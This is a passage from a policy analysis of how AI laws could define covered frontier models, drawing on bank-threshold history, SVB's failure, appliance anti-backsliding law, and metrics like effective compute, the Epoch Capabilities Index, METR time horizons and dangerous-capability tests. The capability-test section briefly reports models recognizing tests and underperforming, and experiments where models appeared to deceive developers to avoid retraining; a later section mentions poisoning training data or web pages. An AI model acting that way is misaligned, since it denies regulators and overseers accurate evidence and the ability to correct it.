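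Congress itself made the largest change in 2018, when the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act raised the general threshold from $50 billion to $250 billion. If Congress had tied the original figure to national output, as it did for mergers, the threshold would have been about $70 billion that year. The law automatically exempted the five domestic banks with $50 billion to $100 billion in assets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Enhanced Prudential Regulation of Large Banks*. Another 11 banks had between $100 billion and $250 billion.

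Congress let the Fed still apply the standards to banks in that middle group, even though they fall below the new threshold. Under the current U.S. Code, the Fed may apply any of the standards to a bank with at least $100 billion in assets if it decides this is appropriate to prevent risks to financial stability or to promote the bank's safety and soundness. It must consider the bank's riskiness, complexity and other features, and it can act by an order for one bank or a rule for many.

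| Bank's assets | Before 2018 | Since the 2018 law |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion to $100 billion | Stricter standards apply | Exempt from most of them |
| $100 billion to $250 billion | Stricter standards apply | Fed may apply them, with reasons |
| $250 billion or more | Stricter standards apply | Stricter standards apply |

Section 165 still contains the raise-only clause, but it now also includes a limited power to cover companies below the general threshold. Congress could do something similar for AI by keeping 10^26 as the general threshold and letting the Under Secretary cover a model down to 10^25 after finding that it could cause one of the harms in the bill. Small developers' models would still be exempt below 10^25, and the Under Secretary could cover a large company's dangerous model even if efficient training kept it below 10^26.

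### What the failure of Silicon Valley Bank shows about the threshold

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after depositors rushed to withdraw their money. Its parent company had grown from $71 billion in assets to more than $211 billion between 2019 and 2021, which moved it from the range that Congress had exempted into the range where the Fed had discretion.

The Fed had already decided how to use that discretion. In 2019 it sorted large banks into four categories and gave SVB's category, the lowest, lighter requirements. The Federal Reserve's own review, published in April 2023, compared these with the requirements that SVB would have faced without the 2018 law and the Fed's related rules:

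| Requirement | Rules in force | Without the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Full liquidity coverage ratio | Did not apply | 91% in December 2022 and 83% in February 2023, against a minimum of 100% |
| Main capital ratio, end of 2022 | 12.1% | 10.4% |
| First capital plan | April 2022 | April 2019 |
| First stress test by the Fed | 2024 | 2020 |

The liquidity coverage ratio compares a bank's easily sold assets with the cash it could lose in 30 days of stress:

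liquidity coverage ratio = high-quality liquid assets ÷ expected net cash outflows over 30 days

To reach 100%, SVB would have needed about $8 billion more in such assets in December 2022 and about $14 billion more in February 2023. Its capital ratio would have been lower under the older rules, which counted $1.9 billion of losses on securities that SVB had not yet sold.

The review blames the threshold only in part. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* first says that the bank's directors and managers failed to control its risks, then that supervisors underestimated the problems and acted too slowly. The last of its four findings is that the changes after 2018 reduced standards and encouraged less assertive supervision. It adds that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure", though they would probably have made the bank more resilient.

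That caution is justified. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion on March 9, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day. An extra $14 billion would not have covered that run, although a bank that had faced stress tests since 2020 might have corrected its weaknesses before depositors panicked. The full liquidity ratio also did not depend on the $50 billion threshold. Under the older rules, it applied to banks with at least $250 billion in assets or $10 billion in foreign exposure, and SVB's foreign exposure would have met the second test. The Fed calculated that SVB would have met a reduced requirement, set at 70% of the full ratio.

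Others dispute even this limited blame. The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* notes that the liquidity ratios were not necessarily designed to catch problems like SVB's, because they treated some of its troublesome assets and deposits fairly favorably. The American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed* argues that the Fed should have blamed inflation and its own interest-rate increases instead of the 2018 law. According to *Silicon Valley Bank failure*, a commentary by the law firm Davis Polk, the Fed inspector general's report linked the looser rules to weaker supervision only for the period when SVB had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets, the range that Congress had exempted automatically.

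In 2026 the Fed commissioned an outside firm, Starling, to conduct another review. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* explains that Fed staff had prepared the earlier review quickly and with a limited scope. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, presented the new review's preliminary results on September 18 in a speech, *Initial findings from independent review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2026). According to Once's *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (2026), Bowman said that supervisors knew or should have known of SVB's vulnerabilities by March 2022, and that the looser rules had not caused their delays. The review instead blamed a culture in which examiners thought doing nothing was safer than making a mistake.

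Senator Elizabeth Warren called the review an attempt to rewrite history. Senators had already questioned Starling's independence in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), because the firm appeared to have close ties to Randal Quarles, who led the Fed's 2019 changes. They also noted that Bowman had voted for those changes. According to Campbell's *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (2026), the Fed had not released the full report as of September, and the preliminary findings mainly reassess three earlier government reviews. EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026) reported that Bowman cited the review again in testimony published on November 30.

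Bowman's main claim is compatible with the most important part of the 2023 review, because SVB could have had both hesitant supervisors and weak requirements. Bowman was explaining why supervisors were slow, while the review also calculated how much less liquidity and capital the new rules required. The evidence supports the view that raising the threshold left the bank less resilient, but not the stronger claim that it caused the failure.

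For AI law, the speed of SVB's growth may matter more than the dispute over blame. The bank tripled in size in two years but had several years to comply with each new requirement, so it failed before its first Fed stress test. Fed examiners could inspect SVB and demand changes throughout, even when the stricter standards did not apply. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer below 10^26 operations would have no comparable supervisor to notice a problem.

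### Appliance standards and the ban on weakening them

The Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975 led to minimum efficiency standards for household appliances. In 1987, Congress wrote standards into the statute and told the Department of Energy to review them by set dates. Congress also added what lawyers call an anti-backsliding rule, section 325(o)(1) (42 U.S.C. 6295(o)(1)), which forbids any amended standard that "decreases the minimum required energy efficiency" of a product.

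The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered the rule in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Abraham* (2004). The case concerned central air conditioners, which the government rates by their seasonal energy efficiency ratio (SEER). A higher number means more cooling for the same electricity. The 1987 law set a minimum of 10 for the most common type. On January 22, 2001, two days after a new President took office, the department published a regulation raising the minimum to 13 from 2006. The new administration postponed the regulation's effective date, first for two months and then indefinitely. In May 2002 it withdrew the regulation and set a minimum of 12 instead.

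The department argued that the ban on weakening standards did not apply until a new standard took effect. The court held that the ban applied from the day the standard was published. Otherwise, the department could escape a limit Congress had placed on it at any time by postponing its own rule. The court therefore struck down the minimum of 12.

The appliance law is a full ratchet because the department could not undo its own increase, even though manufacturers did not yet have to comply with it and the replacement was still stricter than the 10 that Congress had chosen.

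This decision bears on whether the Under Secretary could reverse an increase under the FRONTIER Act. A developer would cite the court's statement that an agency has only the powers Congress gives it, and its refusal to recognize an inherent power to reconsider a published rule. If a court read the bill as a full ratchet, the developer could also argue that an increase becomes irreversible on publication. If that argument succeeded, an Under Secretary who discovered a mistake during the 180 days before an increase took effect could not withdraw it.

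On balance, though, the case helps the argument for a fixed floor. The court accepted that an agency can ordinarily amend or rescind a rule through a new rulemaking, but said that the Energy Department could not do so here because section 325(o)(1) of the appliance law expressly prohibits weaker standards. The FRONTIER Act authorizes increases in the thresholds and does not expressly prohibit repealing an increase.

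The two ratchets also protect different people. Raising an efficiency standard makes the law stricter, so the appliance ratchet protects those who benefit from the standard by preventing the regulator from relaxing it. Raising a compute threshold exempts more models, so the FRONTIER Act's clause protects AI developers from a stricter law. The appliance ratchet also follows technology, because better engineering usually makes efficient air conditioners cheaper to build. Since a given AI capability takes less compute over time, a compute ratchet that followed technology would permit only reductions.

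Such a ratchet would also have drawbacks. If the Energy Department sets a standard too high, manufacturers can challenge it in court within 60 days, but after that only Congress can relax it. Similarly, a regulator that could only lower a compute threshold would be unable to exempt models that had proved harmless. A ratchet also does not make a regulator act. The department had to decide on new air-conditioner standards by January 1, 1994, but published them seven years late.

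### What an indexed compute threshold would have to measure

An index could keep a compute threshold at the same level of capability without giving the regulator much discretion. Following the merger formula, Congress could set:

threshold this year = original threshold × (compute now needed for a reference capability ÷ compute needed in the base year)

If the reference capability needed 2 × 10^26 operations in the base year and 8 × 10^25 a year later, the ratio would be 0.4, and a threshold of 10^26 would fall to 4 × 10^25. Comparing each year with the base year, as merger law does, would keep an error in one year's measurement from carrying over to the next.

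The reference capability would have to be a specific task with a fixed pass mark, such as breaking into a standard test network in a set number of attempts. A general capability index would be easier to obtain but might not track the dangers the law targets. Since the compute needed for cyberattacks and for biological weapons may fall at different rates, the statute would have to specify whether the threshold follows the fastest decline or an average.

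The smallest amount of compute needed for a dangerous capability is harder to measure than GNP. Government statisticians already collect the data for GNP, but no agency records this minimum. Existing models give only an upper limit, because a developer might reach the same capability with less compute than anyone has yet tried. A regulator could pay for test runs of different sizes, but at the price assumed in SB 1047, a single run of 5 × 10^25 operations would cost $50 million. Requiring large developers to report results from their own smaller runs would be cheaper.

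The index would also need fixed rules for what to count. In the earlier example, a student model used 2 × 10^24 operations and learned from a teacher trained with 2 × 10^26. If the student passed the test and the index ignored the teacher, the measured requirement would fall a hundredfold, and the threshold would drop from 10^26 to 10^24 in one step. The test would have to allow every model the same tools and inference compute. Otherwise, a more efficient way of using an old model could be mistaken for a drop in the compute needed to train a new one.

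Measurement error would be much larger than for GNP. Epoch AI's estimates from benchmark scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and an error of that size could put the threshold in the example as low as 1.8 × 10^25 or as high as 8.8 × 10^25. Congress could limit the effect of such errors by capping how much the threshold can change in any one year and by setting a minimum that only legislation could lower, as it did for banks at $100 billion.

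Unlike GNP, the index would rarely rise. Once developers know how to build a capability with 8 × 10^25 operations, the smallest known requirement can only stay the same or fall, apart from corrections to earlier measurements. Under a raise-only clause, such an index would almost never change the threshold.

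## Metrics that could track capability better than training compute

A legislature could base its threshold on what a model can do, how much its developer spends or how many people use it, instead of using an index to adjust a compute threshold. Some of these measures would cover an efficient model that a fixed compute threshold misses. But all of them are less convenient than compute, which CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, considers fairly easy to define, measure and verify.

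*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Rules that rely on layers of proxies easily stop serving their purpose, especially once developers start optimizing for the measure. Testing capability directly removes one layer, but a regulator would still have to judge how much risk a given capability poses.

### Effective compute with an official efficiency factor

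A law could keep its threshold at 10^26 but count effective compute instead of raw operations, using an efficiency factor that an agency publishes each year:

effective compute = operations used × official factor for the year training began

If the factor is 1 in 2026 and 3 in 2027, a model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations is exempt in 2026. The same training run in 2027 counts as 1.2 × 10^26, so the law covers it. A developer can still do the calculation before training if the agency publishes the factor early enough.

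Anthropic used this measure in its first safety policy (2023), which called for new tests of dangerous abilities after each fourfold increase in effective compute. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from the AI developer Cohere, recommended dynamic thresholds more generally.

Errors in the factor compound if the agency assumes a constant rate. If it assumes that efficiency triples every year, the official factor after four years is 81, and the law covers models from about 1.2 × 10^24 operations. That threshold is about five times too low if efficiency has really doubled each year, and almost eight times too high if it has grown fivefold each year. The agency would need to measure efficiency again each year, and would face the same difficulties as with any index of this kind.

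Using one factor for the whole industry also ignores differences in efficiency among models trained in the same year. Cohere mentions that Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many parameters. A separate factor for each company would be more accurate but hard for outsiders to check. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for example, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might have helped other developers. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

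### Distance from the leading model

A relative threshold covers every model within a set distance of the best or largest one. Article 3(64) of the EU's AI Act does this in words, by defining high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The Center for Data Innovation cites this definition with approval because it moves with the frontier. A legislature could express the same idea as a number:

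- *By compute:* the law covers any model trained with at least a tenth of the operations used in the largest known training run.
- *By capability:* the law covers any model that scores within, say, 10 points of the best model on an agreed index.

Either version keeps the list of regulated models short without an agency having to revise anything. But the compute version doesn't account for efficiency, and its threshold rises whenever a company trains a larger model. The capability version covers an efficient model that comes close to the leading models.

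Both versions let dangerous abilities spread below the threshold. Suppose the best model scores 174, so the law covers models that score 164 or more, including one at 166 that can carry out a serious cyberattack. If a rival then releases a model that scores 180, the threshold rises to 170 and the model at 166 becomes exempt, though it is just as dangerous as before. Legislators could prevent this by adding a fixed score above which models are always covered.

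Relative thresholds are also hard for companies to plan around, because a developer's duties depend on what its competitors release while its model is still training, and the most capable model may be one a competitor has not announced.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A law could also set its threshold at a fixed score on a general index of capability, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks into one scale. A single benchmark would not last long enough, because benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. Once a benchmark saturates, most new models score close to the maximum, so it no longer distinguishes between them.

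The index connects old and new benchmarks through models that have taken both. Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve for each benchmark, in essence:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 150 should score 50%, and one with a capability of 160 should score 73%. The fit estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. Epoch AI then scales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's capability is 130 and GPT-5's is 150. A single number makes sense only if models that do well on one kind of test also do well on others, and they generally do. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, compared with 0.79 within a category.

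Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives index scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11, 2026 put GPT-6 Astra at 169 and the newer Claude Fable 5.2 at 174. GPT-6 Astra's three-point increase probably comes from the change Epoch AI made to its statistical method that month. If a law had set its threshold at 168, GPT-6 Astra would have become regulated without any change to the model. Epoch AI explains that scores can shift slightly as new results come in, even if the method stays the same, because it fits all the data jointly. A statute would therefore have to specify one version of the index and what happens when Epoch AI replaces it.

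A threshold of 150 would cover any model as capable as GPT-5, however little compute its developer had used. That is its main advantage over a compute threshold, but a general score can miss a specialized danger. Epoch AI warns that highly specialized models may score low despite being very capable in their own field. It publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which can rank models differently from the general score. GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Fable 5.1 overall but scored 164 in software engineering, compared with 167 for Fable 5.1.

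Developers can also train for the benchmarks. Epoch AI acknowledges that this makes some models look more capable than they are, and sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do it more. Under a legal threshold, a developer that wanted to avoid regulation could instead leave out training that raises benchmark scores, or limit outside access so that Epoch AI could not collect the four results it requires for a general score.

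Governments would also have to consider who runs the index. Google DeepMind funded the paper that describes the method, and some DeepMind researchers helped write it, but Epoch AI owns the index and controls it independently. A public agency could avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest by running its own version with secret tests.

### METR's task time horizon

METR measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which a model should succeed half the time. METR hires professionals to attempt most of the tasks, runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve:

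chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ horizon)^steepness)

With a horizon of four hours and a steepness of 1, a model has an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a 16-hour task. The horizon measures task difficulty rather than how long the model works, since models usually finish these tasks several times faster than people do.

METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon of the leading models doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold a year, so a 40-hour threshold would clearly separate this year's best models from last year's.

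It would separate models of similar ability much less reliably. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The upper end is 6.5 times the lower end, equivalent to nearly ten months of progress at the current rate. The interval was wide because only 5 of METR's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more. METR has since added longer tasks, but it must keep doing so as models improve.

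Adding new tasks can also change the estimates for models that have already been tested. METR (2026) revised its task collection in January, which raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. GPT-5's horizon rose from about 2 hours and 17 minutes to about three and a half hours. Under a legal threshold of three hours, the revision would have moved GPT-5 from exempt to regulated.

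*How to game the METR plot*, a critique posted online, argues that people draw large conclusions from very few tasks, with only 14 in the range that mattered most at the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, but METR's curve put its time horizon at 59 minutes because it failed every task lasting two to four hours. A company that knew which tasks determined the result could raise its model's score by training for them.

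The measure also favors work that a computer can check. METR's November update included tasks that require judgment, such as designing a new AI evaluation. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found a similar gap at Epoch AI, where six models were given real tasks from the organization's work. None met the standard for an employee, including the two with the highest ECI scores.

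This matters less for cyberattacks, where success is easy to check. For a weapons project that depends on months of judgment about uncertain results, a long time horizon on software tasks may overstate the danger.

### Tests for specific dangerous capabilities

The most direct measure is whether a model can do the thing the law is meant to prevent. Alongside its compute threshold, President Biden's 2023 executive order included a definition based on whether models showed, or "could be easily modified to exhibit," high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk. Its examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically, and evading human control.

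The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing center, develop a capability-based definition with industry and update it regularly. The testing center already evaluates models, including DeepSeek's. A government can test those without the company's cooperation because the weights are public. But the center's estimate that DeepSeek was about eight months behind is relative, and a safety law would need an absolute measure, such as whether a model can take over a standard test network.

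A legal test of this kind automatically accounts for gains in training efficiency, since a model passes or fails regardless of its training compute. Its limits are practical. A few failures are weak evidence that a model lacks a capability. If a model succeeds on 1% of attempts, it will fail ten attempts in a row about 90% of the time. To be 95% confident that the success rate is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 attempts with no successes. The tester must also give the model good tools and enough inference compute, or the result will understate what a determined attacker could achieve.

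A model may also recognize a test and perform worse than it could. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) mention preliminary experiments in which advanced models appeared to deceive their developers to avoid having their goals changed by training. They say it is disputed whether such experiments predict behavior outside the laboratory. A regulator could reduce the risk by making tests resemble ordinary use and by first fine-tuning the model on similar tasks, which would make it more likely to show an ability it was hiding.

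Ball and Ramakrishnan's main objection is that if a company becomes subject to a law only when it discovers a dangerous capability, it has a reason not to look for one. The public relies heavily on these companies to investigate their own models, so everyone could end up less informed. This objection is persuasive against a law triggered only by voluntary test results, but much weaker against one that requires certain developers to run the tests regardless of what they expect to find.

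Test results also come late. A developer can test a partly trained model, but Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a capability may be impossible to determine until training ends, and sometimes even after that. A law that relied on tests alone would give the government no notice of a large training run.

Legislators can target one danger without requiring tests of models by setting a lower compute threshold for models trained on one kind of data. The 2023 order used 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. The Treasury Department's rule on investment in Chinese AI, in effect since January 2025, prohibits certain deals involving models above 10^25 operations, or above 10^24 if developers trained them mainly on biological sequences, as Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn describe. Developers can calculate in advance whether a model will exceed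 these thresholds, but the thresholds become outdated just as general ones do. AlphaFold, at about 10^20 operations, was already far below both biological thresholds.

### Company spending and revenue

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies rather than models. Ball had argued against compute thresholds on the blog Hyperdimensional before they wrote their paper, and he later joined the White House's science office. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. In 2025 they estimated that five to ten American companies were producing frontier systems.

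They argue that companies change more slowly than models, so legislators would need to update a spending threshold less often than a compute threshold. They also point to risks that do not come from any one model. A company might fail to protect a valuable training method from foreign spies, or run hundreds of small models together as one powerful system. A law about individual models would be poorly suited to both risks. A law about the company could require regular reports on everything it trains, stores or uses, and nobody would have to decide when an updated model counts as new.

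American law already regulates many banks and insurers this way. A more recent proposal in Lawfare would place all frontier AI developers under a self-regulatory organization, an industry body whose rules would have the force of law. Companies could appeal its decisions to a government supervisor and then to a federal court.

Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that a company might split its spending among several subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. They reply that courts and regulators already deal with similar tricks in banking, labor and bankruptcy law, and that an attempt by one of a handful of AI companies would be obvious. They find it harder to answer the objection that dangerous capabilities might spread to many smaller developers, and admit that they have no very good solution for models behind the frontier. They still believe the largest companies would need special rules.

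A fixed spending threshold also exempts more capable models each year. Suppose a dollar buys 1.4 times as many operations each year and efficiency triples. A given budget then buys 4.2 times (1.4 × 3) as much effective compute each year. After two years, a company spending just under $1 billion could buy about 18 times as much effective compute, compared with a ninefold increase under a fixed compute threshold. A spending threshold therefore becomes outdated faster in this respect, even though the list of large companies is more stable.

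The sample threshold would also exempt some models that current laws cover. A company that spends $900 million a year, a quarter of it on one training run, could afford about 2.25 × 10^26 operations in that run at the price assumed for SB 1047. California would treat the resulting model as a frontier model, but Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text would not cover the company.

Revenue tracks capability less well than spending does. A new company with $5 billion from investors can train one of the world's most capable models before it has a product or any revenue. Under SB 53, it would not face the strictest duties until its annual revenue passed $500 million. Revenue does indicate whether a company can afford to comply, so it is more useful for deciding how heavy the duties should be than for deciding which models are dangerous.

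### Scale of use

The number of users measures how far a failure would spread. The EU's AI Act lists this number among the criteria for designating a model. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the European market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users there.

Ball and Ramakrishnan explain why wide use can make a model dangerous even if it has no catastrophic abilities. If hundreds of millions of people and businesses rely on one system, an attacker could disrupt many services at once by hiding malicious instructions in the system's training data or in web pages it reads. This risk depends little on the size of the training run.

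But a count of users does not help with the dangers that most frontier AI laws address. One person could make a pathogen with a model that nobody else uses. A company might use its most powerful model only internally, so the model would have no customers to count. If a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody knows how many people run copies. User numbers are also available only after release, although a company with an established product can predict them fairly well.

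### The candidates compared

The table includes a fixed compute threshold for comparison. The fifth column shows whether each rule can start covering models trained with less compute without a regulator or legislature amending it.

| Measure | Known before training | Follows efficiency | Outsiders can verify it | Can move down in compute without a new decision | Predictable for companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
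| Fixed training compute | Yes | No | Mostly | No | Yes |
| Effective compute with an official factor | Yes | On average | Mostly | Yes | Yes, if the agency publishes the factor early |
| Share of the largest training run | Only if the largest run is public | No | Poorly | Only if the largest run shrinks | No |
| Distance from the most capable model | No | Yes | With access to both models | Yes, but the ability required rises | No |
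| Fixed score on the ECI | Only as a forecast | Yes | With access to the model | Yes | Partly, since scores can shift |
| Fixed METR time horizon | Only as a forecast | Yes | With access and several weeks | Yes | Partly, since new tasks change results |
| Test for a dangerous capability | No | Yes | With access to the model | Yes | Partly |
| Company spending | Yes | No | Through an audit | No | Yes |
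| Company revenue | Yes | No | Through an audit | No | Yes |
| Number of users | No | No | Not for published weights | Yes, for popular models | Mostly |

Three hypothetical models show how much the choice of metric matters. The first is a very large model that a well-funded company with no product trained using outdated methods. It is weaker than models anyone can download. The second is a distilled model that acquired the ability to break into computer networks from its teacher model. A small company has published its weights. The third is an efficient reasoning model that a leading company runs for hundreds of millions of people, and it can also break into networks. The example assumes that the law is two years old, efficiency has tripled each year, the largest training run took 10^27 operations, and the best ECI score is 174.

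| Rule | Large, inefficient model | Small distilled model | Widely used reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^26 operations | 3 × 10^26: covered | 2 × 10^24: exempt | 7 × 10^25: exempt |
| More than 10^26 effective operations (official factor 9) | 2.7 × 10^27: covered | 1.8 × 10^25: exempt | 6.3 × 10^26: covered |
| At least a tenth of the largest run | 3 × 10^26: covered | 2 × 10^24: exempt | 7 × 10^25: exempt |
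| Within 10 points of the best ECI score | 138: exempt | 148: exempt | 166: covered |
| ECI score of at least 145 | 138: exempt | 148: covered | 166: covered |
| Time horizon of at least 3 hours | 1 hour: exempt | 4 hours: covered | 48 hours: covered |
| Passes a network break-in test | Fails: exempt | Passes: covered | Passes: covered |
| Developer spends over $1 billion a year on AI | $2 billion: covered | $30 million: exempt | $8 billion: covered |
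| Developer earns over $500 million a year | Nothing: exempt | $5 million: exempt | $6 billion: covered |
| More than 50 million users | 200,000: exempt | Unknown: exempt | 300 million: covered |

A law against catastrophic risk should cover the second and third models and could safely exempt the first. Only the fixed ECI score, the time horizon and the break-in test do that. The ECI score and the time horizon succeed partly because of where the example sets their thresholds. If the ECI threshold were 150 instead of 145, the rule would miss the distilled model, and a four-hour horizon is too close to the three-hour threshold, given METR's margin of error. The break-in test doesn't depend on a general score, but it works only if someone tests a small company's model.

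### Combining a low compute filter with capability tests

Heim and Koessler's view of compute as a first filter suggests a two-stage law. Any developer planning a run above a fairly low number of operations, such as 10^25, would notify the regulator and have the model tested for a few dangerous capabilities. Heavier duties, such as a safety framework and an outside audit, would apply only to models that showed at least one of those capabilities. The government would have notice before training, and a large but weak model would face only the tests. Because testing would be compulsory above the compute threshold, a developer could not avoid the heavier duties by choosing not to test.

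The filter still has to be low enough, because a model must get past both stages to be regulated. Suppose 80% of dangerous models exceed the compute filter, and the tests detect 90% of the dangerous models they are used on:

share found when the law requires both = 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%

share found when either is enough = 1 − (0.2 × 0.1) = 98%

The second figure assumes that the two measures' errors are independent and that someone also tests models below the filter. That approach would also cover every harmless model above the filter. A two-stage law is the better compromise if the regulator can lower the filter when dangerous models start to appear below it. With a raise-only clause, the 80% in the example would shrink every year, and better tests could not make up for the loss.

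A filter of 10^25 would miss the small distilled model in the table. The law could cover it by also requiring tests for any model trained in substantial part on the outputs of a model that had passed a dangerous-capability test. For models with published weights, the government could do the testing itself, as it did with DeepSeek's. That would spare small developers most of the cost and find some dangerous models whose developers had ignored the law or never heard of it.

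Another combination uses compute to decide which companies to regulate. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a law could apply company-wide duties to any developer that has trained at least one model with 10^26 operations, perhaps only if it also spends above a certain amount. They consider this a sensible intermediate step toward a spending threshold. Such a rule would cover a leading company's efficient models once the company had trained a single large one, which improves on the FRONTIER Act's model reports. It would still miss a company that had never needed a large run. A law that applied to developers meeting either a spending test or a capability test would cover that company if its model met the capability test, as well as every very large developer.

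The workload for a regulator would be considerable but not extreme. Epoch AI had found 33 models above 10^25 operations by mid-2025, and GovAI's upper forecast is 306 by the end of 2028, which implies about 80 new models a year. METR says that one time-horizon evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. A team that tested one model at a time could handle 26 to 52 a year, so the regulator would need two to four teams for tests of that size. It would also need people to write new tests as old ones saturate or leak into training data.

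The cost to developers would depend on the test. If one attempt to break into a test network costs $200 in computing, 300 attempts cost $60,000. At SB 1047's assumed price, a training run of 10^25 operations costs $10 million, so the test would add 0.6% to that cost. Tests in which biologists must judge a model's advice would cost more and take longer.

Uncertainty may trouble companies more than the cost of testing. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn accept that the criteria for regulation must be clear and warn that a qualitative test with many parts would discourage innovation. A two-stage law can set a numerical threshold at each stage, but a developer would not know until late in training whether it faced the heavier duties. Legislators could let the developer release the model under temporary restrictions, such as keeping the weights private, while it prepared the safety framework and audit.
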